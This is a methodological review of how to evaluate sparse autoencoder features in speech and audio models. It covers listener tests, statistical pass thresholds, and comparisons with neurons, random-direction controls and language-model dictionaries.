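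In a second, better controlled test, Singh and colleagues generated music while adding a feature's direction to the model's activity. Ten people each heard ten sets of clips. Each set contained an example of the feature's sound and three candidates: one generated with the feature added, one with a random direction of the same size added, and one with no change. Listeners matched the example to the clip with the feature added in 66 of 100 sets and to each of the others in 17, compared with about 33 each if they had guessed. The features came from the 50 that responded best to this treatment, so the result does not describe typical features.

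For speech, the closest study is by Diwan and colleagues, who asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether labels fitted individual clips. They tested 50 features of Qwen3-TTS that had passed their automatic checks and 50 that had not. For each feature, they used five clips that activated it and five that did not, with two or three ratings per clip. Listeners were right 64.4 per cent of the time for the features that had passed and 51.0 per cent for the others; chance was 50 per cent.

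Only 92 of the 500 features originally sampled had passed. Weighting the two groups accordingly gives an average of about 53.5 per cent, so most labels in the sample were almost useless to these listeners. Even the labels that passed did worse with people than with Gemini, which had to classify at least 75 per cent of held-out clips correctly for a label to pass. Gemini may detect distinctions that crowd workers miss, or it may have repeated its own mistakes when judging. Selection also contributes to the gap, because some features passed partly through luck on 20 clips. Diwan and colleagues do not report agreement between listeners, although two or three ratings per clip would have been enough to calculate it.

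*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) also had listeners rate the emotion and naturalness of generated speech. The method strengthens six features at once for each emotion, so the ratings do not test the label of any single feature.

No published study appears to have asked listeners to write labels specifically for the sparse features of a speech encoder or generator. Some of the 50 concepts in the AR&D study may have been speech features, since its recordings included about 10,000 clips of emotional speech, but the study does not report results for them separately.

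### Lessons from tests of audio explanations

Researchers who explain sound classifiers have run listening tests on a similar problem. Their methods extract the part of a recording that led to the classifier's decision and play it as a sound. *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022) compared its method with an older one, SLIME, on street recordings from New York. Fifteen people each heard ten recordings, with the classifier's answer and both extracts, and rated from 0 to 100 how well each extract corresponded to "the part of input audio associated with the given class".

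Listeners preferred the new method for music, dogs and alert signals, and SLIME for machinery impacts. They had no clear preference for the other classes. The 150 sets of ratings covered seven classes, or about 21 per class, so the comparisons for single classes are fairly weak. Parekh and colleagues used only recordings in which the class was audible. This is a good rule for feature studies too, because listeners cannot judge how well a sound was extracted if they cannot hear it in the original recording.

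Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, asked 15 people the same question about nine recordings, but also told them to pay attention to audio quality. On five new mixtures of two sounds, their method averaged 64.0 and a version tuned for better sound averaged 67.2, compared with 50.8 for Parekh and colleagues' method. But the tuned version was less faithful to the classifier. In an automatic test on similar mixtures, the classifier was more confident on the extract than on the full recording in 61 per cent of cases with the standard version and 46 per cent with the tuned one.

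Listeners thus gave higher ratings to extracts that were a worse guide to the classifier's decision. Asking about correspondence and sound quality separately would at least show how much of the preference was about sound quality. *LMAC-TD* (2024), a follow-up with 19 participants and nine recordings, again combined both in one score. With sparse features, researchers who clean up or lengthen a clip to make it more pleasant risk removing the detail that activated the feature.

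### When the sound is too short to recognise

A voice with a pitch of 100 hertz completes only two cycles in a 20-millisecond frame. Singh and colleagues call music clips this short almost imperceptible. A steady hiss may still be recognisable, but a frame from the middle of a /t/ could be silent or contain only a click. Cutting the frame out abruptly also adds clicks at its edges.

A single frame is only 2 per cent of a one-second window, so listeners will tend to name whatever stands out in the window, usually a word or the speaker. Automatic labels may have the same bias. Of the 92 features that passed Diwan and colleagues' checks, 72 had labels describing types of voice. When the researchers extended the search to the rest of the layer, features whose clips fell into five or fewer groups of similar voices made up 19.5 per cent of the eligible features but 63.7 per cent of those that passed.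 Diwan and colleagues suggest that timbre may simply be easier for the judge to detect and describe.

One remedy is to play the window twice, with and without the active part, and ask listeners what changed. Replacing the active part with silence leaves an obvious gap, while noise is smoother, but people often "hear" a speech sound that noise has covered, an effect called phonemic restoration. Using both versions may be best. Researchers also need to run each edited clip through the model, because if the feature still fires, they have removed the wrong part.

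Another option is to make the moment when the feature is active louder, or everything else quieter, with gradual changes at the edges. Doubling the amplitude (an increase of 6 decibels) is clearly audible, but it can make an ordinary syllable sound stressed, so this method does not suit features that may respond to loudness or emphasis. Clips that do not activate the feature need the same edit at a random moment, because listeners could otherwise identify the activating clips by the editing alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, took this precaution with text by highlighting random words in the passages that did not activate the feature.

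As in the harder detection tests, each activating clip is paired with a clip from the same speaker that doesn't activate the feature, so listeners can't use the voice to tell them apart. The pairs come from many speakers, but this doesn't guarantee a variety of voices. The features that passed Diwan and colleagues' checks typically covered 26 speaker identities, yet many of those people sounded alike.

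### A two-way choice test

In one listening test, a person hears three clips that activate a feature, then two new clips, and chooses which of the two belongs with the first three. Vision researchers have long used similar tests with images. Listeners need no label or technical vocabulary, and because they must choose one of the two clips, a reluctance to say "yes" cannot affect the score. To test a label instead, researchers can replace the three example clips with the written label.

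With 20 such trials per feature, the chance of getting at least k right by guessing is

P(at least k) = [C(20, k) + C(20, k + 1) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2²⁰

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 20. The chance is 0.058 for 14 or more correct answers and 0.021 for 15 or more, so a feature needs 15 to pass at the usual 0.05 level.

Whether 20 trials are enough depends on how recognisable the feature is. The table gives the probability of passing for different levels of true accuracy.

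| True accuracy | 20 trials (15 needed) | 40 trials (26 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 65% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 85% | 0.93 | Above 0.99 |

A test with twenty trials will detect most features that people recognise easily, but it will miss three-quarters of those for which listeners' true accuracy is 65 per cent. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no audible meaning.

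The formula assumes independent trials, so each trial needs new clips from separate recordings. Five people judging the same 20 pairs do not provide 100 independent trials, because one misleading pair can lead all five to the same wrong answer. Giving each listener different pairs reduces this problem.

Activation strength also affects how recognisable a feature is. Paulo and Belrose tested 56 features of a small language model by trying to pick the odd one out of five passages themselves. The other four passages all activated the feature, at strengths from the same tenth of its activation range. Paulo and Belrose were right 65 per cent of the time overall and 78 per cent at the strongest activations, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. An audio study that used only the most strongly activating clips would probably overstate how recognisable its features are. Paulo and Belrose also mixed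 the features in random order because a person, unlike a model starting each trial afresh, remembers earlier examples.

If listeners choose among five clips, the pass mark drops to 8 out of 20, because the chance of getting 8 or more right by guessing is 0.032. But listeners can't look back at five clips as they could at five text passages, so they have to remember the sounds or replay them.

### Testing many features

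If researchers test 100 features and none has an audible meaning, about two will still score 15 or more out of 20 by chance. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 0.05 significance level by the number of features, which gives 0.0005 and raises the pass mark to 18. But a feature with a true accuracy of 85 per cent would then pass only 40 per cent of the time.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false passes among the features that pass, and its threshold depends on how many features score highly. With 100 features, a score of 16 is enough if at least 12 features reach it, and a score of 15 is enough if at least 42 do. This suits a study meant to produce a list of recognisable features, where a few mistakes are acceptable.

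No correction is necessary if the study addresses only one question, such as whether a labelling method works on average. Such a study is better run with many features and few trials for each. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for text. For each of 50 features, three annotators each used a written label to choose between a passage that activated the feature and a similar one that did not. With labels from the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct out of 50, or 87 per cent. One choice per annotator is far too few to judge a single feature, but the average over all 50 is useful for judging the method.

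Time also limits how many features a study can test. At 10 seconds per trial and 20 trials per feature, one listener needs about five and a half hours to test 100 features. Testing all 6,144 features in one of the Whisper dictionaries would take about 340 hours, so human studies will have to rely on samples. A random sample of all active features, including those with poor automatic scores, would allow conclusions about the whole dictionary.

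### Agreement and expertise

Raw agreement overstates how consistent listeners are, because two people who guess on two-way trials give the same answer half the time. Two listeners who are each right on 75 per cent of trials, with independent errors, agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by rescaling agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. In this example, kappa is (0.625 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.25. If kappa is much higher than expected from the listeners' accuracy, they are making the same mistakes, and the pairs they both got wrong are worth examining.

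Paulo and Belrose's two human judges largely agreed about which of 40 text features were easy. Their accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.87, with only three to five trials per feature. But two listeners could both do well on the same audio feature while one relied on the vowel and the other on the speaker. Asking each listener for a written label after the last trial would reveal this. Someone who does not know which feature each label belongs to could then group labels with the same meaning, such as "hissing" and "s sound". One researcher listening informally, as Sadov did with Whisper, cannot make this comparison.

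There is little evidence on whether trained phoneticians do better than lay listeners, and nobody appears to have compared the two groups on the same audio features. Wu and colleagues thought their crowd workers had probably done badly because it is hard to describe what a group of sounds has in common.

Phoneticians are probably better at writing labels and marking times. They would recognise the quick tap in the American "water", which a lay listener or Gemini might label "t". But their training, like a prompt that asks for phonetic properties, could lead them to name a phone when the feature responds to something else. Lay listeners are suitable for two-way choices if they speak the language of the recordings, since people often miss distinctions that their own language doesn't use. It therefore makes sense for phoneticians to write the labels and lay listeners to test them. If the lay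 listeners do well with example clips but poorly with the label, the problem is probably the label.

### Controls for a listening study

Listeners, like language models, can find something in common among almost any clips. A study therefore needs to include some sets of clips that do not come from a feature, without telling the listeners. In the free-labelling task, these sets show how often people invent a pattern. Faisal and colleagues tried randomly chosen clips in their automatic evaluation but do not report doing so with the experts.

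Completely random clips are a weak control. A feature's clips may all be clean recordings of adult men, so listeners could choose correctly without noticing the sound that activates the feature. A stricter control uses clips from the same collection with the same mix of speakers and loudness, chosen without regard to the feature's activation. If listeners score 72 per cent on real features and 62 per cent on these matched controls, most of the margin over chance could come from broad similarities between the recordings.

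Like model judges, listeners need a test with known answers, such as aligned /s/ sounds edited in the same way as the other clips. If listeners do poorly on this test, researchers should change the clips before drawing conclusions about the features.

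## Comparing sparse features with neurons and random controls

A sparse autoencoder is worth training only if its features are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. For example, if 80 per cent of the features in a dictionary each respond to one recognisable sound, that is a large improvement when 20 per cent of the neurons do the same, but no improvement when 80 per cent do. The features also have to be easier to interpret than random directions, because even unrelated clips can seem to have something in common.

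### Fifty neurons in Whisper's smallest version

Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, labelled neurons in the smallest version of Whisper, whose encoder has four layers. For each neuron in the third layer, Reid searched 10,000 two-second clips for the strongest activations, made the sound louder around those moments and listened. Reid gave sound labels to 40 of the first 50 neurons. Most labels were speech sounds such as "m" or "th", but two were noise and one was a microphone turning on.

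The neurons are listed in no meaningful order, so the first 50 are roughly a random sample of the layer. On that assumption, Reid could probably have labelled between 67 and 89 per cent of the layer's neurons (a 95 per cent interval), which leaves fairly little room for a dictionary to do better. However, the labels come from one person listening to the clips that activated each neuron most strongly, with no test on new clips and no sets of unrelated clips as a control. The result may not hold for other layers. On the forum LessWrong, Reid (posting as EllenaR) reported finding nothing recognisable in the first two layers and guessed that they respond to frequency patterns.

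When Reid listened to weaker activations, neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j", and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". Reid concluded that both were polysemantic. Sadov objected that neuron 1's sounds are very alike, and the same objection probably applies to neuron 3. If "c" and "g" are the first sounds of "cat" and "goat", they differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate. Eight of Reid's 40 labels list alternatives like these, including "b/d" and "e/i". Counting all eight as failures would lower the success rate from 80 to 64 per cent.

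Sadov repeated the search and found that the strongest activations of these neurons matched Reid's table. The label for neuron 38, Reid's microphone neuron, was less certain. In the notes to the accompanying code, *FREUD*, Sadov suggests that the neuron may respond to the start of an exclamation.

### Why negative activations also mark "m"

Neuron 0's highest activations fall on "m". Sadov expected its strong negative activations to indicate that no "m" was present, but they also fell on "m". Neuron 1 had negative values between −0.17 and −0.15 just before and after strong positive peaks, which Sadov took as evidence that the neuron does not encode sound linearly.

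The function that produces these values suggests a simpler explanation. Whisper's neurons use GELU, which multiplies the input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x:

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

| Input | −3 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −0.004 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.84 | 3.00 |

The lowest possible output is −0.17, at an input of about −0.75. Lower inputs give outputs close to zero. If a neuron's input is usually well below −0.75, it passes through that value as it rises for a strong "m" and again as it falls. The most negative outputs would then occur at the edges of the same "m" sounds that produce the peaks.

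Isolated negative activations of neuron 1 tended to fall on "s" and sometimes on "r" or "t". These could be partial matches that raise the input only to around −0.75. Checking the inputs to GELU would test this explanation. For comparisons with sparse features, which are never negative, the simplest approach is to use those inputs or count only the positive outputs.

### The same sounds in the dictionaries

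Reid and Sadov both trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of this small model. Sadov's first had 200 entries, and the second, a TopK autoencoder, had several thousand. Many of the sounds that Sadov found in them were already in Reid's list of neurons:

| Sound | Neurons | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| "m" | 0 | 85 (small dictionary), 2666 (large) |
| "r" | 14 | 4985 (large) |
| "w" | 7, 47 and 49 | 0 (large) |
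| "ch" and "sh" | 1, along with "j" | 101 (small) |
| "p" and "b" | "p" in 19 and 33; "b" in 24, along with "d" | 3855 (large), for both |
| Microphone noise | 38 | 2523 (large), possibly mouth noise |

Sadov thought some features mixed similar phones because the dictionary was small, but its size cannot be the whole reason, because a feature in the larger dictionary still covered both "p" and "b". In the largest version of Whisper, a feature from a dictionary of more than 35,000 entries covered "t" and "d". The sounds in each pair differ only in voicing, so the model may treat each pair as one category in that layer.

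Some features responded to something other than phones. One in the small dictionary fired at boundaries between words, even without a silence. In the largest Whisper model, feature 7744 fired on pauses where a writer would put a comma, and making it 100 times stronger filled the transcript with commas. But Sadov's notes describe a similar neuron, number 1110 in the smallest Whisper model, that activates before such pauses.

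Sadov also trained a dictionary on a large Whisper model with AudioSet, a collection of general sounds. Some features responded to one kind of sound, such as feature 5098 to laughter and feature 9077 to keyboard clacking. Others responded to several kinds. Feature 1750 responded to bleating, laughter and bird calls, and feature 17967 to bells, buzzing and honking.

These examples show that dictionaries contain recognisable features, but not how common they are. Sadov usually found features by playing a recording, noting which fired most strongly and checking them on other clips. This favours features that respond to familiar sounds. Neither Reid nor Sadov reports how many of 50 randomly chosen features could be labelled, so there is no figure to compare with the 40 of 50 neurons that could be.

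### How training affects neurons

Wu and colleagues compared neurons in models trained in different ways. AST had learned to classify sounds from labelled examples. BEATs had first learned to predict hidden parts of unlabelled recordings, and the researchers then trained either the whole model or only its last layer on ESC-50's classes.

To judge neurons without a listener, Wu and colleagues sorted the sentences in all the captions into 11 clusters. They counted a neuron as interpretable if at least four of its most activating clips had captions with a sentence in the same cluster. In AST, the share of uninterpretable neurons fell from the early layers to the later ones. In BEATs with only a new last layer, the share stayed about the same across layers. Retraining all of BEATs made the deeper neurons more selective. Wu and colleagues concluded that supervised training gradually narrows what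 neurons respond to, while self-supervised training encourages polysemantic neurons.

The comparison between the two BEATs models is the best evidence for this, because they started from the same weights, whereas AST differs from BEATs in other ways. However, the clips came from ESC-50, which was also used for the supervised training, so neurons that had learned its classes would have top clips with similar captions. A neuron in the BEATs model without this training could respond consistently to an acoustic property that captions leave out and still count as uninterpretable.

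The test also needs a baseline. If one cluster contained common remarks such as "the recording is clear" and 70 per cent of captions included one, four or more of five random clips would share that cluster 53 per cent of the time. Another measure, the number of adjectives in a neuron's description, is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues took a falling number in AST as a sign that neurons were becoming more selective, but a low number in self-supervised BEATs as a sign that a neuron's clips had little in common.

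A separate experiment did include a random control. For each ESC-50 class, the researchers removed the neurons whose labels mentioned that class and measured how much the model's output fell for clips of that class and for other clips.

| Neurons removed from AST | Fall for the chosen class | Fall for other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 at random | 13.52 | 13.48 |
| About 2,800 chosen from written summaries | 10.73 | 6.83 |
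| About 3,300 chosen by matching class names with captions | 7.18 | 7.41 |

The written summaries identified neurons that mattered more for the chosen class, while the labels from a fixed list did no better than chance. In BEATs with only a new last layer, even the summaries gave a difference of 0.10. This fits the conclusion about polysemantic neurons, though Wu and colleagues suggest that other neurons in that model may compensate for those removed.

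If the pattern extends to speech models, neurons will compare more favorably with sparse features in Whisper, which learned from transcripts, than in HuBERT, which did not. These experiments do not test this prediction, because the two models studied classify everyday sounds.

### Raw activations as a baseline

Faisal and colleagues ran their whole labelling pipeline on both the raw activations and the sparse features of Qwen2-Audio, and the two scored very differently. The monosemanticity scores below come from their ablation table, which is probably the correct one, and the naming scores from their main results table.

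| | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Highest monosemanticity score, layer 5 | 0.68 | 7.01 |
| Highest monosemanticity score, layer 16 | 1.02 | 7.85 |
| Highest monosemanticity score, layer 26 | 1.14 | 9.31 |
| Naming F1, layer 26 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The raw activations, however, are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons, and nobody expects such coordinates to have individual meanings. Sadov reports in *FREUD* that looking at single coordinates of Whisper's residual stream did not reveal any features a person could understand. One coordinate just alternated between high and low about every 0.7 seconds. The large gap therefore shows that sparse features are better than a poor set of units, but not that they are better than neurons. The same is true of the experts' much higher ratings for the sparse features.

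The scoring also puts raw activations at a disadvantage because they can be negative. The rule for ranking clips multiplies mean activation by the share of tokens above zero, so the "least representative" clips for a raw coordinate may not be those with the lowest activation. For example, a clip with −3 on every token has a product of zero, because no tokens are above zero. A clip with −3 on 60 per cent of tokens and +1 on the rest has a mean of −1.4 and a product of −0.56, so it ranks lower despite its higher mean activation.

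Another reason for caution is that sparse features with randomly chosen clips scored 2.13 for monosemanticity and 0.15 for F1, about twice the figures for raw activations. Meaningless units should score about the same as random clips. They might score lower if the same few unusual recordings ranked first for many coordinates, since this would produce many near-identical names. The highest of about 33,000 features also has an advantage over the highest of about 4,100 coordinates, but this effect is too small to explain the whole gap.

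### When a raw coordinate does just as well

Aparin and colleagues found that one or two coordinates of HuBERT's last layer could identify a spoken vowel about as well as one or two sparse features. This result is compatible with the idea that residual-stream coordinates are meaningless, because a coordinate can separate two classes without having a meaning of its own.

Suppose the letter "A" differs from the other vowels by a vector that points in a random direction, and that the recordings vary equally in every direction. The largest of the vector's 768 coordinates will typically be about 12 per cent of its length. If the difference is 25 standard deviations along the full vector, it will be about 3 standard deviations along that coordinate. A cut-off halfway between the groups would then classify about 93 per cent of recordings correctly. The coordinate would also vary with the speaker,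 the consonants and other properties of the recording.

The test was also easy because the same five speakers appeared in the training and test recordings, and each vowel had only about ten test recordings. Detecting a vowel with one sparse feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is monosemantic, since an ordinary coordinate can also detect one.

The dictionary had more of an advantage when erasing vowels. With the standard penalty on the classifier's weights, this took 160 to 400 sparse features, or 3 to 6 per cent of the dictionary. Aparin and colleagues report that it took a larger number of HuBERT's own coordinates, which means more than a fifth of the 768.

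### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues tested how well a dictionary could score if part of it stayed random. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on the language model Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the columns that rebuild the activity keep their random starting values. The encoder still learns when each feature should fire.
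- In the soft-frozen version, the columns can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the directions that determine when each feature fires stay random. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The interpretability test used 200 randomly chosen features from each dictionary. GPT-4o mini labelled each feature from up to 15 passages, then judged which of 100 other passages activated it. Half of those 100 did, so guessing would score 0.50. The ordinary BatchTopK dictionary averaged 0.90, and the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract).

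The table gives three other measures. Probing uses one feature to predict a property of a text, such as its language. Editing changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, while leaving other facts unchanged.

| BatchTopK dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
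| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot confirm that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders themselves.

There are good reasons not to read 0.87 against 0.90 as "random features are just as interpretable". A feature's label depends on when it fires, and in the soft-frozen version the encoder is free to learn this. The decoder can learn a lot as well. If r is a column's random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the column can move to

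d = 0.8 r + 0.6 u

Its cosine similarity with u is then 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so each column can move a long way towards a useful direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a column has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but it may be useful at a lower similarity.

The frozen encoder is a stricter control for labels, and it did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of its features scoring above 0.7. Full training also had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

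Korznikov and colleagues considered the objection that features might be meaningful in groups even if not individually. When probing used five features instead of one, the best restricted dictionaries were still only 3 to 8 per cent behind. They also pointed out that researchers usually label and change features one at a time, so individual meanings matter.

The 30 per cent figure still shows that random directions in a trained model can produce quite a few features with good labels, so a handful of convincing examples is not evidence that training the dictionary helped.

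### Random controls for audio

Neither Aparin and colleagues nor Faisal and colleagues report results for a partly random dictionary. Aparin and colleagues compared their highest-ranked features with random selections from the same dictionary, which tests the ranking rather than the dictionary. The closest audio control comes from Diwan and colleagues, who found that random directions outperformed sparse features when the classifier could use all of them.

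A full set of controls would vary the dictionary and the model separately:

| Model | Dictionary | Conclusion if the scores match the ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | Random directions with learned thresholds | Learning the directions did not improve the scores |
| Untrained encoder | Fully trained | The scores do not depend on what the encoder learned |
| No encoder, only the spectrogram | Fully trained | Grouping similar sounds is enough to get these scores |

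Korznikov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found features even in transformers with random weights. A random-weight control may be even more important for audio, because a spectrogram already shows loudness, silence and hissing, and an untrained encoder scrambles this information without necessarily destroying it. A dictionary trained on that encoder's activity could well contain a feature for silence and another for /s/, but would probably be less likely to contain one that detects /b/ across many voices and neighbouring vowels. Reporting the control separately for each phone would therefore be more informative than a single average.

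Researchers could build the untrained encoder by keeping Whisper's architecture and shuffling the trained weights within each matrix, which preserves their overall size. They would then train a dictionary on it with the usual settings and repeat the phone test, on which the ordinary Whisper dictionary scored 0.92. If the control scored 0.85, the sounds themselves and the generous scoring rule would explain most of the original result, whereas a score of 0.30 would show that Whisper's training clearly matters.

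HuBERT needs two random controls because its initial convolutional layers are also trained. One would randomise only the transformer layers to test what they add, and the other would randomise all the layers to test the whole model.

### Whether a second training run finds the same features

A dictionary starts from random weights, so a second run with another random seed may find different features. Aparin and colleagues checked this for HuBERT by comparing when features fired. They divided the number of frames on which both features fired by the number on which at least one did, and counted the features as a match if the result was above 0.5. Two features that each fire on 100 frames therefore match if they share at least 67.

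They summarise the result as over 50 per cent of features staying consistent across seeds. The full results vary much more:

| Features with a match, out of 6,144 | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech (LibriSpeech) | 419 (7%) | 1,768 (29%) | 2,930 (48%) | 4,295 (70%) | 3,164 (51%) |
| Everyday sounds (FSD50K) | 447 (7%) | 1,395 (23%) | 2,292 (37%) | 2,725 (44%) | 1,826 (30%) |
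| Music (MTG-Jamendo) | 363 (6%) | 1,517 (25%) | 2,537 (41%) | 3,390 (55%) | 2,267 (37%) |

The claim holds for speech in layers 10 and 12 and for music in layer 10, but not for everyday sounds in any of these layers. For Whisper, the published tables compare the final dictionary only with an earlier stage of the same run, so they do not show whether training with another seed would produce the same features.

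Some of the instability may come from incomplete training. Halfway through the original HuBERT run, only 1,532 features in layer 1 had a match in the final dictionary. The percentages may also be too low because they are based on all 6,144 features, including any that never fire and so cannot match anything. If only 2,000 features in layer 1 were active, the 419 matches would be 21 per cent of the active features, compared with 7 per cent of all 6,144.

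Chance probably explains few of the matches. If two features fire independently, each on a share p of frames, their overlap is p / (2 − p), which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above two-thirds. Aparin and colleagues found that features rarely fire on more than half of the frames. But real features do not fire independently, so a measured baseline would be better. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends comparing every stability score with random dictionaries. In its experiments with limited computing power, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoder columns was within 1.5 per cent of the random baseline.

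A match across seeds suggests that a feature does not depend on one run's starting weights, so it is useful to report alongside the label. It does not test monosemanticity, because both runs could learn the same mixture of /s/ and coughing. A feature without a match could also be meaningful. One run might divide /s/ by speaker and another by the following vowel, and both divisions could be real.

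Matches between models are much rarer than matches between two HuBERT runs. In layer 12, 180 HuBERT features had a match in Whisper on speech, compared with 3,164 in the second HuBERT run. This suggests that the dictionaries reflect the model as well as the sound. However, the comparison is sensitive to timing. If one model's feature fires for three frames and the other's fires for three frames starting one frame later, they share two of four frames, and an overlap of 0.5 is too low to count as a match.

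### A fair comparison

Most published comparisons between neurons and features take the two from different places in the model. Training the autoencoder on the neurons' outputs would remove this mismatch. In one layer of Whisper Small, the 3,072 neuron outputs would be both the baseline and the autoencoder's input, so the neurons and the features would describe the same activity on the same recordings. Random directions in the same 3,072-dimensional space would provide a third group for comparison.

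Researchers would then draw equal numbers of active units at random from each group. They would need about 135 units per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 65 and 80 per cent. Taking the highest-scoring units instead would favour the largest group.

Sparse features, neurons and random controls need the same rules for choosing clips. Sparse features fire on 0.8 per cent of frames on average, while a neuron may be positive on a much larger share, so researchers could count a neuron as active only on its strongest 0.8 per cent. This would make the top clips comparable but leave out the weaker "sh" and "ch" activations that Reid heard. A second sample from across each unit's positive range would include them.

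The same labelling model should then name the units in shuffled order, without being told which group each belongs to, and with the option to answer that a unit has no consistent property. A different judge would test the names on recordings from new speakers.

| Share of units with a label that works | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Features well above neurons, neurons close to random directions | The dictionary makes the layer easier to interpret |
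| Features and neurons about equal, both well above random directions | The neurons are already about as easy to label |
| All three about equal | The test cannot distinguish meaningful units from random ones |

Even if the same share of features and neurons had good labels, the dictionary could cover more sounds because it has more units. At 60 per cent, 6,144 features would provide about 3,700 labels and 3,072 neurons about 1,800. The extra labels would be useful only to the extent that they described new sounds, since a dictionary with twenty features for "m" might cover no more sounds than the neurons do.

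## Comparing audio features with language and vision features

Labels for audio features generally do worse in tests than labels for text features. The audio features may be less monosemantic, or they may be just as monosemantic but harder to describe. Researchers need better dictionaries if the features are less monosemantic, and better labelling methods if they are only harder to describe.

### Why scores from different papers do not compare

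The chance level depends on the test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) names OpenAI's simulation and EleutherAI's detection as the two dominant systems for scoring labels of text features. A useless label scores about 0 in simulation, where the score is a correlation, but about 0.5 in detection, so a score of 0.5 is respectable only in simulation.

A simple correction puts guessing at 0 and a perfect result at 1:

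(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Paulo and Belrose picked the odd one out of five text passages 65 per cent of the time. Diwan and colleagues' listeners were right 64.4 per cent of the time about speech features that had passed automatic checks. Guessing would give 20 per cent in the first test and 50 per cent in the second, so the scores corrected for chance are 0.56 and 0.29.

This does not correct for the other differences. A strict judge lowers balanced accuracy, and negatives that resemble the positives lower every score. A text token is often a whole word, while a 20-millisecond frame has to be played inside a longer clip with other sounds. Larger dictionaries tend to have narrower features, which may suit one labelling method better than another.

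Detection scores can differ widely even between two tests on text. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues reported an average of 0.90 for an ordinary dictionary, while van der Ben and colleagues reported 0.66 to 0.69 for a different language model. The average for audio features in CosyVoice3, 0.653, is far below the first result but only slightly below the second.

### Text and audio features in one dictionary

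CosyVoice3 provides the best-controlled comparison because its text and audio features come from the same dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues used the same judge, scoring rule and number of features for both, and text labels still scored 0.921 in layer 20. Differences between models, dictionaries or judges cannot explain the gap between text and audio scores.

A shortage of speech in the training data is also unlikely to be the cause. A second of speech takes up 25 speech tokens but only about three or four text tokens at an ordinary speaking pace, so the dictionary probably learned from far more speech than text.

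Audio labels scored below text labels across the network and never exceeded 0.72. Poor reconstruction is probably not the main reason, because in layer 4 the dictionary rebuilt speech slightly better than text. Explained variance (the share of the variation in the model's activity that the dictionary reproduces) was 0.992 for speech tokens and 0.986 for text tokens. In layer 20, it was 0.080 lower for speech than for text, and fifty active features may be too few to represent speech well in that layer. This reconstruction gap was largest in the late layers, where audio features dominate.

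The comparison cannot show whether a difference in scores comes from the features or from the evidence given to the judge, because only the text examples have the active token marked. The text features may also be unusually easy to label, since they include features for "shrill" in an instruction describing a voice and for four-digit years. Features for irony or formality would be harder to check, and they may be rare in a model whose text consists of voice instructions and transcripts.

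### Duplicate features in Gemma Scope

Aparin and colleagues compared their dictionaries with Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. They applied the same overlap rule they had used to compare training runs, and counted the features that matched another in the same dictionary (duplicates) and those that matched one in the next layer they examined.

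The audio dictionaries have 6,144 features and the Gemma dictionaries have 16,384, so the counts need to be converted to percentages for comparison. The audio figures are for speech in layers 1, 4, 7, 10 and 12, and the Gemma figures are for layers 2, 6, 12, 18 and 24.

| | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, HuBERT | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
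| Duplicates, Whisper | 12.9% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Duplicates, Gemma | 28.9% | 47.8% | 19.4% | 43.4% | 16.7% |
| Matched in next layer, HuBERT | 1.5% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 23.9% | – |
| Matched in next layer, Whisper | 15.0% | 21.1% | 10.3% | 43.8% | – |
| Matched in next layer, Gemma | 20.5% | 19.8% | 19.6% | 17.7% | – |

Aparin and colleagues conclude that their dictionaries are less redundant than Gemma's and have comparable overlap between the last layers. The percentages support this, but they don't fully correct for dictionary size, because a feature in a larger dictionary has more possible partners. If each Gemma duplicate has exactly one partner, a random sample of 6,144 features would include that partner only 37.5 per cent of the time, and the Gemma percentages would fall to between 6 and 18. Whisper's early layers, at about 13 per cent, would then look similar to Gemma's.

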